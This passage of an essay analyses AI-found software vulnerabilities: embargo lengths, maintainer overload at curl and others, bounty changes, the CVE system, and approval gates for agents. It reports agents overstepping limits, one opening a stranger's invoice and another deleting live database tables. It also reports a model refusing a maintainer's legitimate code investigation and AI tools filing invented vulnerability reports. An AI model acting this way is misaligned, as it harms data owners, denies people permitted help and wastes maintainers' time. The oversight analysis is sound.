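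A 30-day limit would have shortened the period in which this could happen, but it would also have halved the time to prepare hosts and distributors. The PHP case therefore supports a shorter embargo only if the same work could have been done in half the time. OpenAI's plan is more flexible because it calls for reconsidering the date if the flaw leaks, attackers use it, or a public patch reveals it.

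### How much a shorter embargo helps

The benefit of a shorter embargo depends on how soon someone else will find the flaw. A simple model assumes a constant rate, so that in every month outsiders find the same share of the flaws that are still secret. If they find a share *p* of all flaws within 90 days, the share they find within *t* days is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/90)

The table applies the formula to two illustrative rates, neither of which is a measurement.

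| Length of embargo | If outsiders find 10% within 90 days | If outsiders find 60% within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.8% | 6.9% |
| 30 days | 3.5% | 26% |
| 45 days | 5.1% | 37% |
| 90 days | 10% | 60% |

Cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 reduces the number of flaws rediscovered during it by between six and seven in every hundred at the low rate, and by about 34 in every hundred at the high rate.

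Measurements from before AI agents are closer to the low rate. In 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and found that between 15% and 20% were found independently by at least two parties within a year. For Android, the figure was 13.9% within 60 days and 20% within 90. A constant rate fits those two numbers almost exactly, although rediscovery slowed after 90 days. The same year, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organization RAND estimated a rate of only 5.7% a year for a private stockpile, which was not a typical sample because its owners had chosen flaws they could exploit in secret.

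The equivalent figure for 2026 would be more useful, but Anthropic reports only that rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve. Any measured rate would also be too low, because attackers who find a flaw don't report it.

A constant rate is a simplification. If AI models find the easy flaws within days and miss the hard ones, most rediscovery happens before day 30, and the new deadline prevents little of it. If a much better model comes out in the second month, a shorter deadline prevents more than the table shows.

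The calculation so far assumes that the maintainer meets the deadline. Suppose every flaw would take the full 90 days to fix under the old rule. Under a 30-day deadline, some maintainers hurry and finish in time, and Anthropic publishes the other flaws unpatched. The shorter deadline reduces the number of flaws that outsiders learn about before a patch exists only if fewer than about 7% of the flaws miss it at the low rate, or about 46% at the high rate. Those are the shares of flaws still secret on day 30 that outsiders would have found by day 90 anyway.

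Even this comparison favors the short deadline, because it treats publication as no worse than a single rediscovery. A researcher who finds the flaw again may report it, whereas publication informs every attacker at once. Publication also alerts owners, who may be able to turn off the vulnerable feature while they wait for a fix.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that many projects will miss the deadline. By November 2, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had sent them. The share that misses 30 days will differ from the unpatched share, because some of those reports were recent or minor and the new deadlines will not cover all such findings. Still, the case for 30 days depends on maintainers patching much faster and on rediscovery becoming more common.

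### Ten minutes after the fix

An open-source maintainer can reveal a flaw by fixing it, because anyone can read the change. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, maintains cohttp, a library for web software written in the OCaml programming language. In August 2026 he received a private report of a flaw, found with Claude Fable, that was much like Satchel's. The library removed the dots that mean "go up one folder" before it decoded the rest of the address, so an attacker could get the dots past the check by writing the slashes encoded as "%2f".

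OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) dates the report of the flaw to August 11, the public proposal of a fix to August 14 and the fix's release to August 20. Madhavapeddy followed normal practice by publishing the proposed fix before the release so that more people could check it. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026), he recalls that his own website began receiving requests matching the flaw about ten minutes after he published the proposed fix. He concluded that automated systems were watching public code repositories.

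The timing is suggestive, but attackers constantly try such tricks on websites, and he does not report that any of the requests succeeded. His own experiment is better evidence. Before examining the fix in detail, he asked an agent to investigate how the affected code handled paths. Claude Fable refused, but the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related problems, and his agent wrote a working exploit in under a minute. An attacker could have done the same after reading a vague question on a mailing list.

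Madhavapeddy also cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when it had their CVE descriptions and 7% when it did not. The sample is small and the model is old, but the gap illustrates how much a hint can help.

Real attackers have been nearly as quick with flaws in obscure software. In April 2026, the maintainers of marimo, a tool for writing Python programs, published an advisory about a serious flaw. *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE*, by the security company Sysdig, reports that the first attempt to exploit it came nine hours and 41 minutes later, on a decoy server the company had set up. Thirteen minutes after that, the attacker copied a file of credentials.

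Attackers also have time after the release, because a fix reaches users slowly. On August 30, ten days after the cohttp release, Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* still listed the library as vulnerable in every version of the operating system it covered. Anthropic waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details, to give users time to update. That delay protects users less when an agent can work out the details from the patch.

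The curl project's response has depended on how serious the flaw is. For a high-severity flaw in October 2026, it prepared the fix in private and brought its next release forward by a few weeks. Stenberg (2026) announced the release a week ahead in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, giving the flaw's severity and CVE number but withholding all other details until the fixed version was available.

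Since October 26, curl has required finders to report low- and medium-severity flaws on its public tracker. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws, but more people can help check each report and fix. He had noticed that whenever curl announced fixes, researchers immediately used AI to search for similar mistakes, and he would rather they did so before the release.

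The cohttp fix was public for six days before users had a fixed release to install, and only the private approach avoids such a gap. curl accepts the gap for lesser flaws because they can do less harm. A project that wants to keep a serious flaw secret should now review the fix in private and publish it together with the release. Madhavapeddy could have asked a few trusted reviewers instead of the public, though their check would have been less thorough. AI models can do some of that private checking, as OpenAI proposes in its plan.

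### Fixes that take longer than a month

Anthropic acknowledges that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. It promises to include guidance with each report, provide a patch or workaround where possible, and agree on a manageable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many findings.

AI has made it much faster to write a patch. OpenAI generated patches for all 948 Linux flaws in its November run. But a maintainer still has to check that each patch closes the hole without breaking anything else. Stenberg found that some of the patches proposed for curl were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Almost two weeks after the scan, 11 of the reported bugs were still open. Willison (2026) quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, as saying that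 GitHub now takes three to four weeks to assign a flaw a CVE number, up from two or three days.

The people who install the fix may need longer still. Suppose a medical scanner contains Satchel, and the manufacturer has to repeat safety tests before updating the scanner's software. Satchel is easy to patch, so Anthropic's exception for software that is hard to deploy might not apply. Anthropic can publish full details on day 35 if the maintainer releases a fix on day 5, but waits until day 60 if he releases it on day 30. A quick maintainer therefore leaves the hospital less time before the details come out.

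Keeping the flaw secret for longer would not solve this, since the public patch already shows attackers where to look. The manufacturer would gain more from hearing about the flaw before the patch is public, as distributors do in OpenAI's plan, but then more people would have to keep the secret.

### Does an agent's accident count as active exploitation?

Deadlines become much shorter once attackers use a flaw, and in the European Union they are set by law. Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

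These reports go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rather than to the public. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, which makes a long embargo hard to maintain. A volunteer like Satchel's maintainer, who sells nothing, generally has no such duty, but a company that sells a product containing Satchel does.

The Act defines active exploitation as use of a flaw by a "malicious actor" without the system owner's permission, and requires reliable evidence of it. Its introductory text excludes flaws that people discover through good-faith testing. An agent's accidental use of a flaw fits neither description well. Suppose the supplier in the invoice example uses billing software from a company that sells it across Europe. The bookkeeper's agent opened a stranger's invoice without permission, but the bookkeeper was neither malicious nor testing anything.

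On a literal reading, the accident is not active exploitation, so the billing company does not have to report it on that ground. The Act also requires reports of severe incidents that affect a product's security, whether or not anyone acted maliciously, but one exposed invoice would probably not be severe enough.

The billing company may not know that the access was an accident, because it would see someone trying invoice numbers in order, as a thief would. Hugging Face treated OpenAI's agents as attackers for days before it learned whose they were. A sensible company would send the early warning and correct it later if the operator came forward. But if the bookkeeper immediately admits what it did, the company may conclude that it has nothing to report, even though another agent could open the same invoices the next day. The EU should clarify that manufacturers must report an agent's unauthorized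 use of a flaw even if nobody intended it.

The AI companies' own policies are also unclear about whether an accident by the company's own agent counts as active exploitation. Anthropic's seven-day deadline applies to flaws under active exploitation, and OpenAI lists evidence of active exploitation as one of its grounds for publishing without consent.

If an agent uses a flaw by accident, others may well find it soon, since the agent found it without looking. But if the agent has stopped using the flaw, publishing within seven days could start the attacks that the deadline is supposed to limit. The operator should tell the owner the same day and treat the flaw as serious, with a 30-day deadline. Seven days would be right if the owner's logs show that someone else has used the flaw, or if the agent left the details somewhere public.

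## Reports in the thousands and the people who must check them

A disclosure deadline assumes that the recipient can start work soon after a report arrives. Satchel's maintainer could, because he had only one report. If forty others had arrived first, he might not have opened the finder's clear and correct report until after she had published the flaw.

### What a correct report costs

In May 2026, Stenberg described what the team behind curl, which runs in an estimated 30 billion installations, has to do besides reproducing a flaw, rating its severity and patching it. Someone has to find out when the mistake entered the code, write the advisory, and discuss all of this with the finder and the rest of the security team.

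AI has made some of this easier. Stenberg notes that reports now often include a good working demonstration of the flaw, which used to be a complicated part of the finder's job. But the reports are repetitive and hundreds of lines long, so they take longer to read. An agent can write another report for very little money, while each one takes a maintainer's time. Even a false report can take a long time to reject, because the maintainer has to show that the reported behavior does not happen.

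### False reports and true ones

In 2025, maintainers complained mostly about "AI slop", reports of flaws that a model had invented. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that slop accounted for about 20% of the reports curl received, which then averaged two a week. Only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, compared with more than 15% in earlier years.

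By May 2026, curl was getting more than one report a day, and Stenberg says slop has practically disappeared since the spring. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of his posts, puts the share of reports that are confirmed back at 15–16%. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, has also seen less slop and more valid reports, according to *AI slop got better, so now maintainers have more work*.

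Many of the remaining reports are true but unimportant. About 43% of the reports that curl received earlier in 2026 described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities. The share was even higher in the batch of 45 findings from Anthropic's OSS Scanner. Curl accepted five as vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The change suggested in the last finding would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix. The scanner therefore found real bugs in 41 cases but usually overstated their importance.

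Google's experience has been worse. On October 1, 2026, it stopped accepting product vulnerability reports under its bounty program for the open-source software it releases, such as the programming language Go. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company as blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". According to daily.dev, Google had already begun asking for stronger proof, such as a patch the project had accepted. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

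Money may explain part of the difference, since Google was still paying for reports and curl had stopped. Google and curl may also be counting differently, because "not valid" could include the ordinary bugs that Stenberg calls accurate. False reports are still a serious problem for programs that pay strangers, but true reports are now the larger problem for widely used open-source projects. A project can refuse to read reports that lack a working demonstration, but it can't responsibly ignore a real vulnerability just because it is busy.

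### How bounty programs responded

curl's bounty, which opened in April 2019, led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. Before ending it, Stenberg tried several ways of discouraging slop, which LWN describes. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, and they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The bounty ended on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive to make things up.

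Reports fell sharply at first, then rose to record levels within months, although curl still paid nothing. Ending the payments may have reduced the slop, but AI models were improving at the same time, so the two causes can't be separated in curl's case. curl was also unusual, because reports to comparable open-source programs, including Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or declined slightly over the year before curl's bounty closed, according to HackerOne's figures.

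On March 27, HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that rewards people who find flaws in open-source software. The fund paid only after a project's maintainers had fixed the flaw, and it gave 80% of the reward to the finder and 20% to the project. HackerOne (2026) said it paused the program because AI-assisted research had shifted the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. The fund had awarded more than $1.5 million, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026).

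GitHub kept paying but divided its bounty in two. Since July 27, researchers with a good record can join a permanent invitation-only scheme, while everyone else uses the public one. GitHub (2026) published these rates:

| Severity | Public scheme | Invitation-only scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

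The public rates are at most half of what GitHub paid before, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). GitHub cited its growing queue as a reason and said it wanted to reward better reports rather than more of them. A researcher qualifies for the higher rates with one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings. A newcomer who qualifies with four medium-severity findings earns $8,000 for work that would have earned an established researcher $30,000.

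Finders can reply that bounties still work and that AI has only changed which flaws are worth looking for. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, makes this case in an interview, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026). Payouts to researchers rose 26% year over year in the first half of 2026, and 68% of researchers in HackerOne's survey said that AI had pushed them toward more complex bugs with higher bounties. Sprague expects routine findings to earn less as automated tools make them easier to find. HackerOne is not neutral, because its business depends on bounties, but the rising payouts suggest that researchers still send valid reports, though they don't show that programs can keep up with the volume.

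### Forty arrive and ten get checked

Suppose a project receives 40 reports a week, can check ten, and takes them in order of arrival. The backlog grows by 30 a week and reaches 60 after two weeks. A report that arrives at that point waits six weeks before anyone opens it. If the finder has set a 30-day disclosure deadline, she publishes 12 days before the maintainer gets to her report.

If *a* reports arrive each week and the project can check *c*, a report that arrives after *t* weeks waits this many weeks:

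(*a* − *c*) × *t* / *c*

In the example, a report that arrives on day *t* waits 3*t* days. Reports that arrive after day 10 wait more than 30 days, and those that arrive after day 30 wait more than 90. Tripling the deadline from 30 to 90 days therefore delays the first missed deadline by only 20 days. After a year, the backlog is 1,560 reports and the wait is three years.

The table applies some possible remedies to the same project. The improvements are assumptions, chosen to show how the remedies combine.

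| Change | Arrive each week | Checked each week | Wait for a report that arrives after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 6 weeks |
| Finders hold back the half that is false or trivial | 20 | 10 | 2 weeks |
| Good demonstrations and patches double the checking speed | 40 | 20 | 2 weeks |
| Better selection and faster checking together | 20 | 20 | None |
| The sender agrees to send ten a week | 10 | 10 | None, but the sender holds back 30 more each week |

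Better selection or faster checking alone slows the growth of the backlog but doesn't stop it. Opening the most serious reports first would also help, if the maintainer could tell which those were. LWN describes a complaint that finders label every report critical, and Stenberg finds that AI models, like many human reporters, are bad at judging severity.

### Does one address invite a thousand reports?

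A project that publishes an address for vulnerability reports invites people to send them. Anti-hacking law does little to limit how many reports a finder can send, because writing to a public address is using it as intended. But the maintainer who set up the address expected each person to report a flaw or two, and set no limit because nobody could have sent a thousand credible reports in an afternoon. An agent's operator now can, and could easily ask first how many people will read them. The invitation is best understood as covering one report or a few, with larger batches requiring the maintainer's agreement.

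This kind of consent differs from permission to test a website. An owner who refuses a test can expect the tester to leave, and that usually ends the matter. If a maintainer refuses a thousand reports, the flaws remain in the software, its users are still at risk, and the finder is left with a collection of secrets that somebody could steal. A maintainer's limit is therefore a good reason to send reports slowly and help with repairs, but not to stay silent about a critical flaw.

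curl withdrew its invitation completely for the month of July 2026. Stenberg (2026) calls this the "summer of bliss". The project's HackerOne page told finders to come back in August, and when someone sent a report to his private address, he ignored it. The rules for organizations that issue their own CVE numbers, as curl does, require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws. Stenberg went ahead anyway, and no such case came up. The maintainers rested, reviewed neglected contributions and enjoyed the work again.

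The pause showed that a project can close for a month without an obvious disaster, though Stenberg could not yet know whether attackers had benefited. It only postponed the work, and curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities.

Signing up for a scan is clearer consent than publishing an address, but it can still leave unsettled how many reports will arrive. A curl maintainer applied to join OSS Scanner in late October, and on November 5 all 45 findings arrived in one automated email. Stenberg acknowledges that the project had asked for them, but he entered them in the public tracker over several days to soften the effect on his team. He may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

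### Remedies on the sender's side

Many programs want a person to review each finding before it goes out. This removes most invented findings. On Anthropic's dashboard, outside firms judged about 94% of the findings they examined to be real. Review is less effective at removing trivial findings, because a reviewer can confirm that a bug exists without knowing what the project counts as a vulnerability. In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits finished a week of work on curl's code, in cooperation with OpenAI, that produced 22 issues. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* wrote that the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. Reviewers should apply the project's own severity rules and send ordinary bugs separately so that nobody has to treat them as urgent.

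Anthropic promises to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch of reports. That would end the queue in the example if nobody else sent reports, but if five companies each agree to send ten a week, the project gets 50. A shared queue could apply one limit to all of them. HackerOne already receives and tracks reports in one place for OpenAI's Patch the Planet program, whose researchers also help develop and test the fixes.

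Attached patches help most when the sender stays to finish the work. Over about a year, engineers from the AI security company Aisle found flaws that led to 35 published curl vulnerabilities and wrote dozens of changes to the code. Stenberg has only praise for them. Unsolicited patches from strangers are likely to help less. Open-source developers consider a quarter of the code changes they receive to be AI slop, according to the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that projects rarely accept changes that maintainers flag as slop and typically close them within three days. Both sources cover code contributions in general, so security patches may do better.

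The results of opt-in scanning also depend on how the findings are reported. Curl moved its October release forward because of a high-severity flaw that OSS Scanner found. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported that flaw on September 15 with a full reproduction, which Stenberg calls awesome, and curl's team confirmed it within hours. The automated batch in November contained nothing as serious and took a lot of reading. A serious flaw gets more attention anyway, but a named person who picks out what matters probably helps a maintainer more than another 40 findings.

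### Limits, deposits and money

GitHub gives newcomers whose past reports on HackerOne fall below a quality threshold up to four initial submissions to prove themselves. This barely restricts honest beginners, and it stops one account from sending hundreds of guesses. It doesn't limit an experienced finder with hundreds of valid reports, and someone with many accounts could get around it unless the platform checks identities, as HackerOne now does for bounty programs.

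A refundable deposit would discourage false reports even from finders with no track record, because a false report would cost them money. Stenberg considered a small fee but rejected it. International payments and refund disputes would create more work, and the fee would keep out some people with genuine findings. Companies that send reports in bulk can afford a deposit and have accounts departments to handle it, so it suits them better than a student who has found one flaw.

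Platforms also use AI to sort the reports that AI helped to write. CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026) says that HackenProof now triages 70% of submissions without a human. That saves a lot of reading, but the figure doesn't show how many genuine flaws the software rejected, which an owner would most want to know.

Funding lets a project check more reports without turning finders away. Google, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI have given $12.5 million to help open-source maintainers handle the surge, according to daily.dev. That is only about ten times what OpenAI spent on one run against Linux, and it has to cover a very large number of projects. The money is for AI tools that help with triage, whereas Stenberg wants companies that use curl to buy support contracts so the project can pay more developers. He kept support open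 to paying customers during the July pause, which gave worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did.

Companies that search at scale should therefore budget for repair as well as search. If finding a flaw costs $1,280, they could still afford the search while paying a maintainer for a day's work on the flaw, and that work is now the bottleneck. They should pay maintainers for time spent checking, whatever the result, so that maintainers have no reason to accept doubtful reports.

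### An approval for every outside action

Syed and Khan propose a stricter form of human review in their paper on the PHP flaws. Under their scheme, an agent may investigate a flaw and draft reports, but software blocks every outside action, such as emailing a vendor or publishing an advisory, unless seven conditions hold:

1. The people and organizations involved are eligible to take part.
2. The evidence is current and within scope.
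3. Enough checking has been done for this particular action.
4. A human with the necessary authority has approved it.
5. The approval matches the exact text and recipients.
6. Nobody has withdrawn the approval, and the state of the case still allows the action.
7. Any institution that has to agree, such as the body that issues the CVE number, has done so.

Suppose an agent finds Satchel's flaw and a reviewer approves a private report to the maintainer. The software ties her approval to a digital fingerprint of the evidence. If the agent then adds a hosting company to the recipients, rewrites the report or tests a different version of Satchel, the approval lapses and she has to review it again. A private report needs only credible evidence and one responsible reviewer, while a public advisory needs stronger evidence and signatures from several designated people, never from an AI system.

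To test the scheme, Syed and Khan wrote 27 kinds of situation and made 25 copies of each, which differed only in the identities involved. One kind met all the conditions, and each of the other 26 had one deliberate fault, such as an expired approval or a substituted recipient. The software accepted all 25 valid cases and rejected all 650 faulty ones. When they removed one safeguard at a time, the software accepted between 25 and 75 faulty cases.

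These results show that the program enforces its own rules. They are little evidence of how the scheme would work in practice, because the same researchers wrote the rules and the cases, and the copies add almost nothing to the original 27. The test included only one kind of valid case, so it also can't show how often the software would block a report that should go out. It involved no AI model, real vulnerability or maintainer. Syed and Khan did not measure how long the human reviews would take. They acknowledge most of these limits and call for a trial with real organizations.

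The proposal would be most useful against reports that are out of date or go to the wrong people. It would also give maintainers a responsible person to question, which many AI-written reports lack. Its effect on volume is less certain. A reviewer who spends an hour on each report can approve 40 in a working week, four times what the project in the example can check. None of the seven conditions concerns how many reports the recipient can check. Adding that as an eighth would be simple, since the software already checks every message before it goes out. A trial could then measure whether reviewers save maintainers more hours than they spend reviewing.

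## What the CVE system records

Syed and Khan's software would hold back some messages until the body that issues the CVE number agrees. According to NIST, the nonprofit MITRE has run the CVE program since 1999 with US government sponsorship. MITRE shares the job of assigning numbers with software makers, open-source projects, research firms, bounty platforms and national response teams around the world, each of which is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA).

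### Who assigns the number

Each CNA publishes a description of the products or flaws it covers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, give the first chance to number a flaw to the CNA whose coverage fits it best, usually the product's maker. Satchel's maintainer is not a CNA, so he asks GitHub, which numbers flaws for the open-source projects it hosts.

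If a flaw is already public and the first CNA refuses to assign a CVE ID or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organization that supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root decides the flaw is real, it must have another CNA assign the ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. Flaws that aren't public have no such deadline. If the CNA agrees that such a flaw is real but won't assign an ID, the finder can ask a CNA of last resort. If the CNA decides the flaw isn't a vulnerability, the finder has to open a dispute.

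Some companies accept reports only through a bounty program that restricts what finders may publish. Under the August rules, a CNA that offers no way to request a CVE number without accepting such restrictions loses its right of first refusal, and the finder can apply elsewhere.

### What counts as a vulnerability

The program defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A CNA should assign a number if it has reasonable evidence of such a weakness and expects the flaw to become public. It doesn't have to wait for a fix. CNAs should normally accept a maker's own conclusion that its product is flawed.

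Settings are harder to judge. A product that is insecure as delivered usually counts as vulnerable, but one that an authorized user later made insecure through a well-documented change usually doesn't. A CNA that can't reach a clear decision should assign a number anyway, so that people can refer to the problem. Some numbers therefore refer to behavior that experts disagree about.

Anyone may dispute a number, a refusal or the wording of a record. According to VulDB's *CNA Rules*, the parties should try to settle the matter themselves before using the program's formal dispute policy, the second version of which took effect in July 2025. A CNA that marks a published record as disputed must explain why in the record.

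### Severity scores and product data

A CVE record can be short, but it must describe the flaw, name at least one affected product and link to a public source. Many security teams get more detail from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where NIST's analysts "enrich" records with severity scores and lists of affected products. A hospital's scanning software can compare such a list with the programs installed on the hospital's machines. Without that list, someone may have to read the description and check by hand.

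On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record. NIST (2026) said that it had enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear a backlog that began in early 2024. It now gives priority to certain groups, including flaws in critical software and flaws that attackers are known to have used. Other flaws appear in the database without added details, unless a user emails to ask for them and NIST has time. NIST also moved all backlogged records published before March 1, 2026, into this unscheduled group.

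*Two Months In* examined the 13,441 non-rejected CVEs published between April 15 and June 15. NIST had prioritized at most 8,342 of them, so at least 38% were not scheduled for enrichment. If all 8,342 qualified, the priority group alone was growing by about 49,000 a year, more than NIST enriched in its record year. The new limits may therefore not prevent another backlog.

NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. For many commercial products, the only score in the database will now come from the product's vendor. Some vendors will be tempted to understate the severity of their own flaws, and fewer people will check their scores.

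The flaws most likely to be left out are those in obscure software, which AI agents can now search cheaply. The flaw in Satchel could easily be among them, even though several thousand applications use the library. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, says that a large and growing share of new CVE records have no machine-readable identifier for the affected software (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). He considers this the program's most important problem.

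### How much of the growth comes from AI

CNAs had published more than 67,000 CVEs in 2026 by mid-September. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 for the full year, but the total had passed 100,000 by November 18, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). If the two totals are comparable, CNAs published about 3,700 CVEs a week in the nine weeks between them, twice the average for the year until then.

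Starks and O'Flaherty both name AI as a cause of the rise, but neither measures its share. Much of the growth came before today's agents. NIST reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and its announcement does not mention AI as a cause. In the first three months of 2026, before Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, submissions were already almost a third higher than a year earlier. CNAs have also changed what they assign CVE numbers to. The Linux kernel's developers, for instance, became a CNA in 2024 and assign numbers to a wide range of bug fixes.

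Little of the growth has been traced to AI. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with about half a percent of the year's CVEs. AI's true share must be larger, because a company that uses a model to find a flaw in its own product doesn't have to mention the model. The jump since September is the best sign of a large effect, since it came as the big AI searches were producing results, but a few large vendors clearing their backlogs could also have caused it. AI probably explains a good part of the recent acceleration but little of the rise before 2025.

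### Money and control since 2025

The US government has always been the program's only funder, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* notes. MITRE's contract nearly ran out in April 2025. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors the program, reportedly extended the contract by 11 months, to March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*. Meanwhile, members of the program's board announced a nonprofit that could take over the list, as Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’* (2025) reports.

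CISA wants to stay in charge of the CVE program and argues that private owners would have conflicts of interest. The Institute for Security and Technology would prefer an internationally governed catalog that other countries help pay for. Supporters in Congress planned to write CISA’s role into law through the 2027 defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could make it harder for the program to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

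CISA published a plan for better records on September 23, 2026, and promised to sustain the CVE program "into the foreseeable future". Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck told Starks that the plan was more the basis for a framework than a framework. She also said the program could already measure many of the signs of success that the plan suggests, but doesn't publish the figures.

### Rules for AI finders

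The numbering rules are the same whether or not an AI agent found the flaw. They mention AI only as a kind of product, and CNAs may not assign or refuse a number solely because the flaw is in an AI system.

The program is, however, trying out extra conditions for AI companies that want to become CNAs. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August 5 describe a Frontier AI Researcher CNA Pilot for organizations with "significant capability and potential scale". The rules for existing CNAs stay the same. An AI company that could assign CVE numbers to its own findings would no longer have to wait in GitHub's queue, but it would be judging its own model's work and would have an interest in a high count. The rule that gives a product's maker the first chance to assign a number limits this risk only where the maker is a CNA, and Satchel's volunteer is not one.

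At the same meeting, the board discussed a CNA that had been putting several vulnerabilities into one record because it had so many to process. Participants generally wanted to keep one record per vulnerability, since security tools rely on telling flaws apart. Bundling would also make the yearly totals less meaningful, because a CNA could halve its count by putting two vulnerabilities in each record.

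### Credit, duplicates and rejected numbers

The description in a CVE record may not credit anyone. CNAs can name people, organizations or tools in a separate, optional credits field. If a researcher at a small firm finds a flaw with Claude, the record might credit her, her firm, Claude, all three or nobody. Counts based on credits therefore give only a minimum for AI's contribution. They can also differ widely, and VulnCheck's count for Anthropic is almost twice the number on Anthropic's own dashboard.

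A credit to a tool also doesn't show how much of the work the tool did. A person may have chosen the target, read the code and used a model to check one idea, or an agent may have done everything from the search to the draft report. Anyone studying what agents can do alone would have to read the advisory or ask the finder.

A flaw should get only one CVE number even when several finders discover it independently, as Calif and Wiz did with a flaw in PHP. CNAs should ask whether a finder has already applied elsewhere. If a flaw gets two numbers anyway, they can merge the records and must reject the redundant one. The list is therefore useful for identifying flaws but poor for measuring how often they are rediscovered, which determines how much a shorter embargo helps. The program could collect better evidence by asking CNAs to record each independent finder and the date of each report.

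CNAs must reject numbers that they never publish. They may also reject a published record, with an explanation, if the vulnerability turns out not to exist. An agent's false report can therefore get a number for a while if a CNA believes it. Companies that advertise the number of CVEs credited to their models should subtract the rejected ones and say how many are disputed.

### A library, a website and an agent

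The CVE system was designed for flaws like Satchel's. Anyone can download the library, and thousands of owners need to know which versions to replace. The flaw gets one CVE number even though it affects many products, because they all share the same vulnerable code. An application that later updates its copy of Satchel doesn't get a new number.

The supplier's invoice page usually gets no CVE number. If the supplier wrote the website for its own use, nobody else runs the code, and CNAs should not number flaws in products that were never publicly available. The rules allow numbers for services that exist only online, with a tag, and encourage disclosure if other people need to act or the flaw could cause significant harm. But once the supplier has fixed its page, its customers have nothing to install. If the flaw is in billing software that the supplier bought, other buyers have the same problem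 and it should get a number, even though the agent could have opened the same invoice in the same way.

The flaw in Australia's Medicare portal would get a CVE number only if it was in software that others use or the portal qualified as a public service. Many of the flaws that agents come across by chance are on websites like this one, so the CVE list is a poor guide to how often agents make such finds.

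In their paper on vulnerabilities without a CVE, Salomon and colleagues, of the security vendor Bluebear Security, argue that an agent may exceed its permission without any flaw in the product. They note that agent software can also have ordinary flaws. CVE-2025-55284 was in the step where Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks its user for confirmation, and Anthropic patched it. But in their case of the deleted database tables, every component worked as documented. The developers had turned off approvals while the agents could reach passwords for the live databases. Under the CVE numbering rules, such a change of settings is not normally a vulnerability, though the setting might have been one if the product had come with approvals turned off.

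Salomon and colleagues propose that companies keep their own record of such a setup, which they call an agentic posture vulnerability. It has to meet four conditions:

1. The setup lasts beyond a single event.
2. It applies to work that the company expects its agents to do.
3. The agent can cause a serious effect.
4. That effect goes beyond the agent's task, lacks a required check beforehand, or would be too hard to trace afterward.

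The record stays open until someone has narrowed the agent's access, added the missing check or formally accepted the risk. For the database case, the recommended fixes are read-only access by default, temporary extra access when a task needs it, and separate approval before an agent deletes anything. The company would then retest every affected setup. Blocking only the command that caused alarm wouldn't be enough, because the agent could do something else with the same password.

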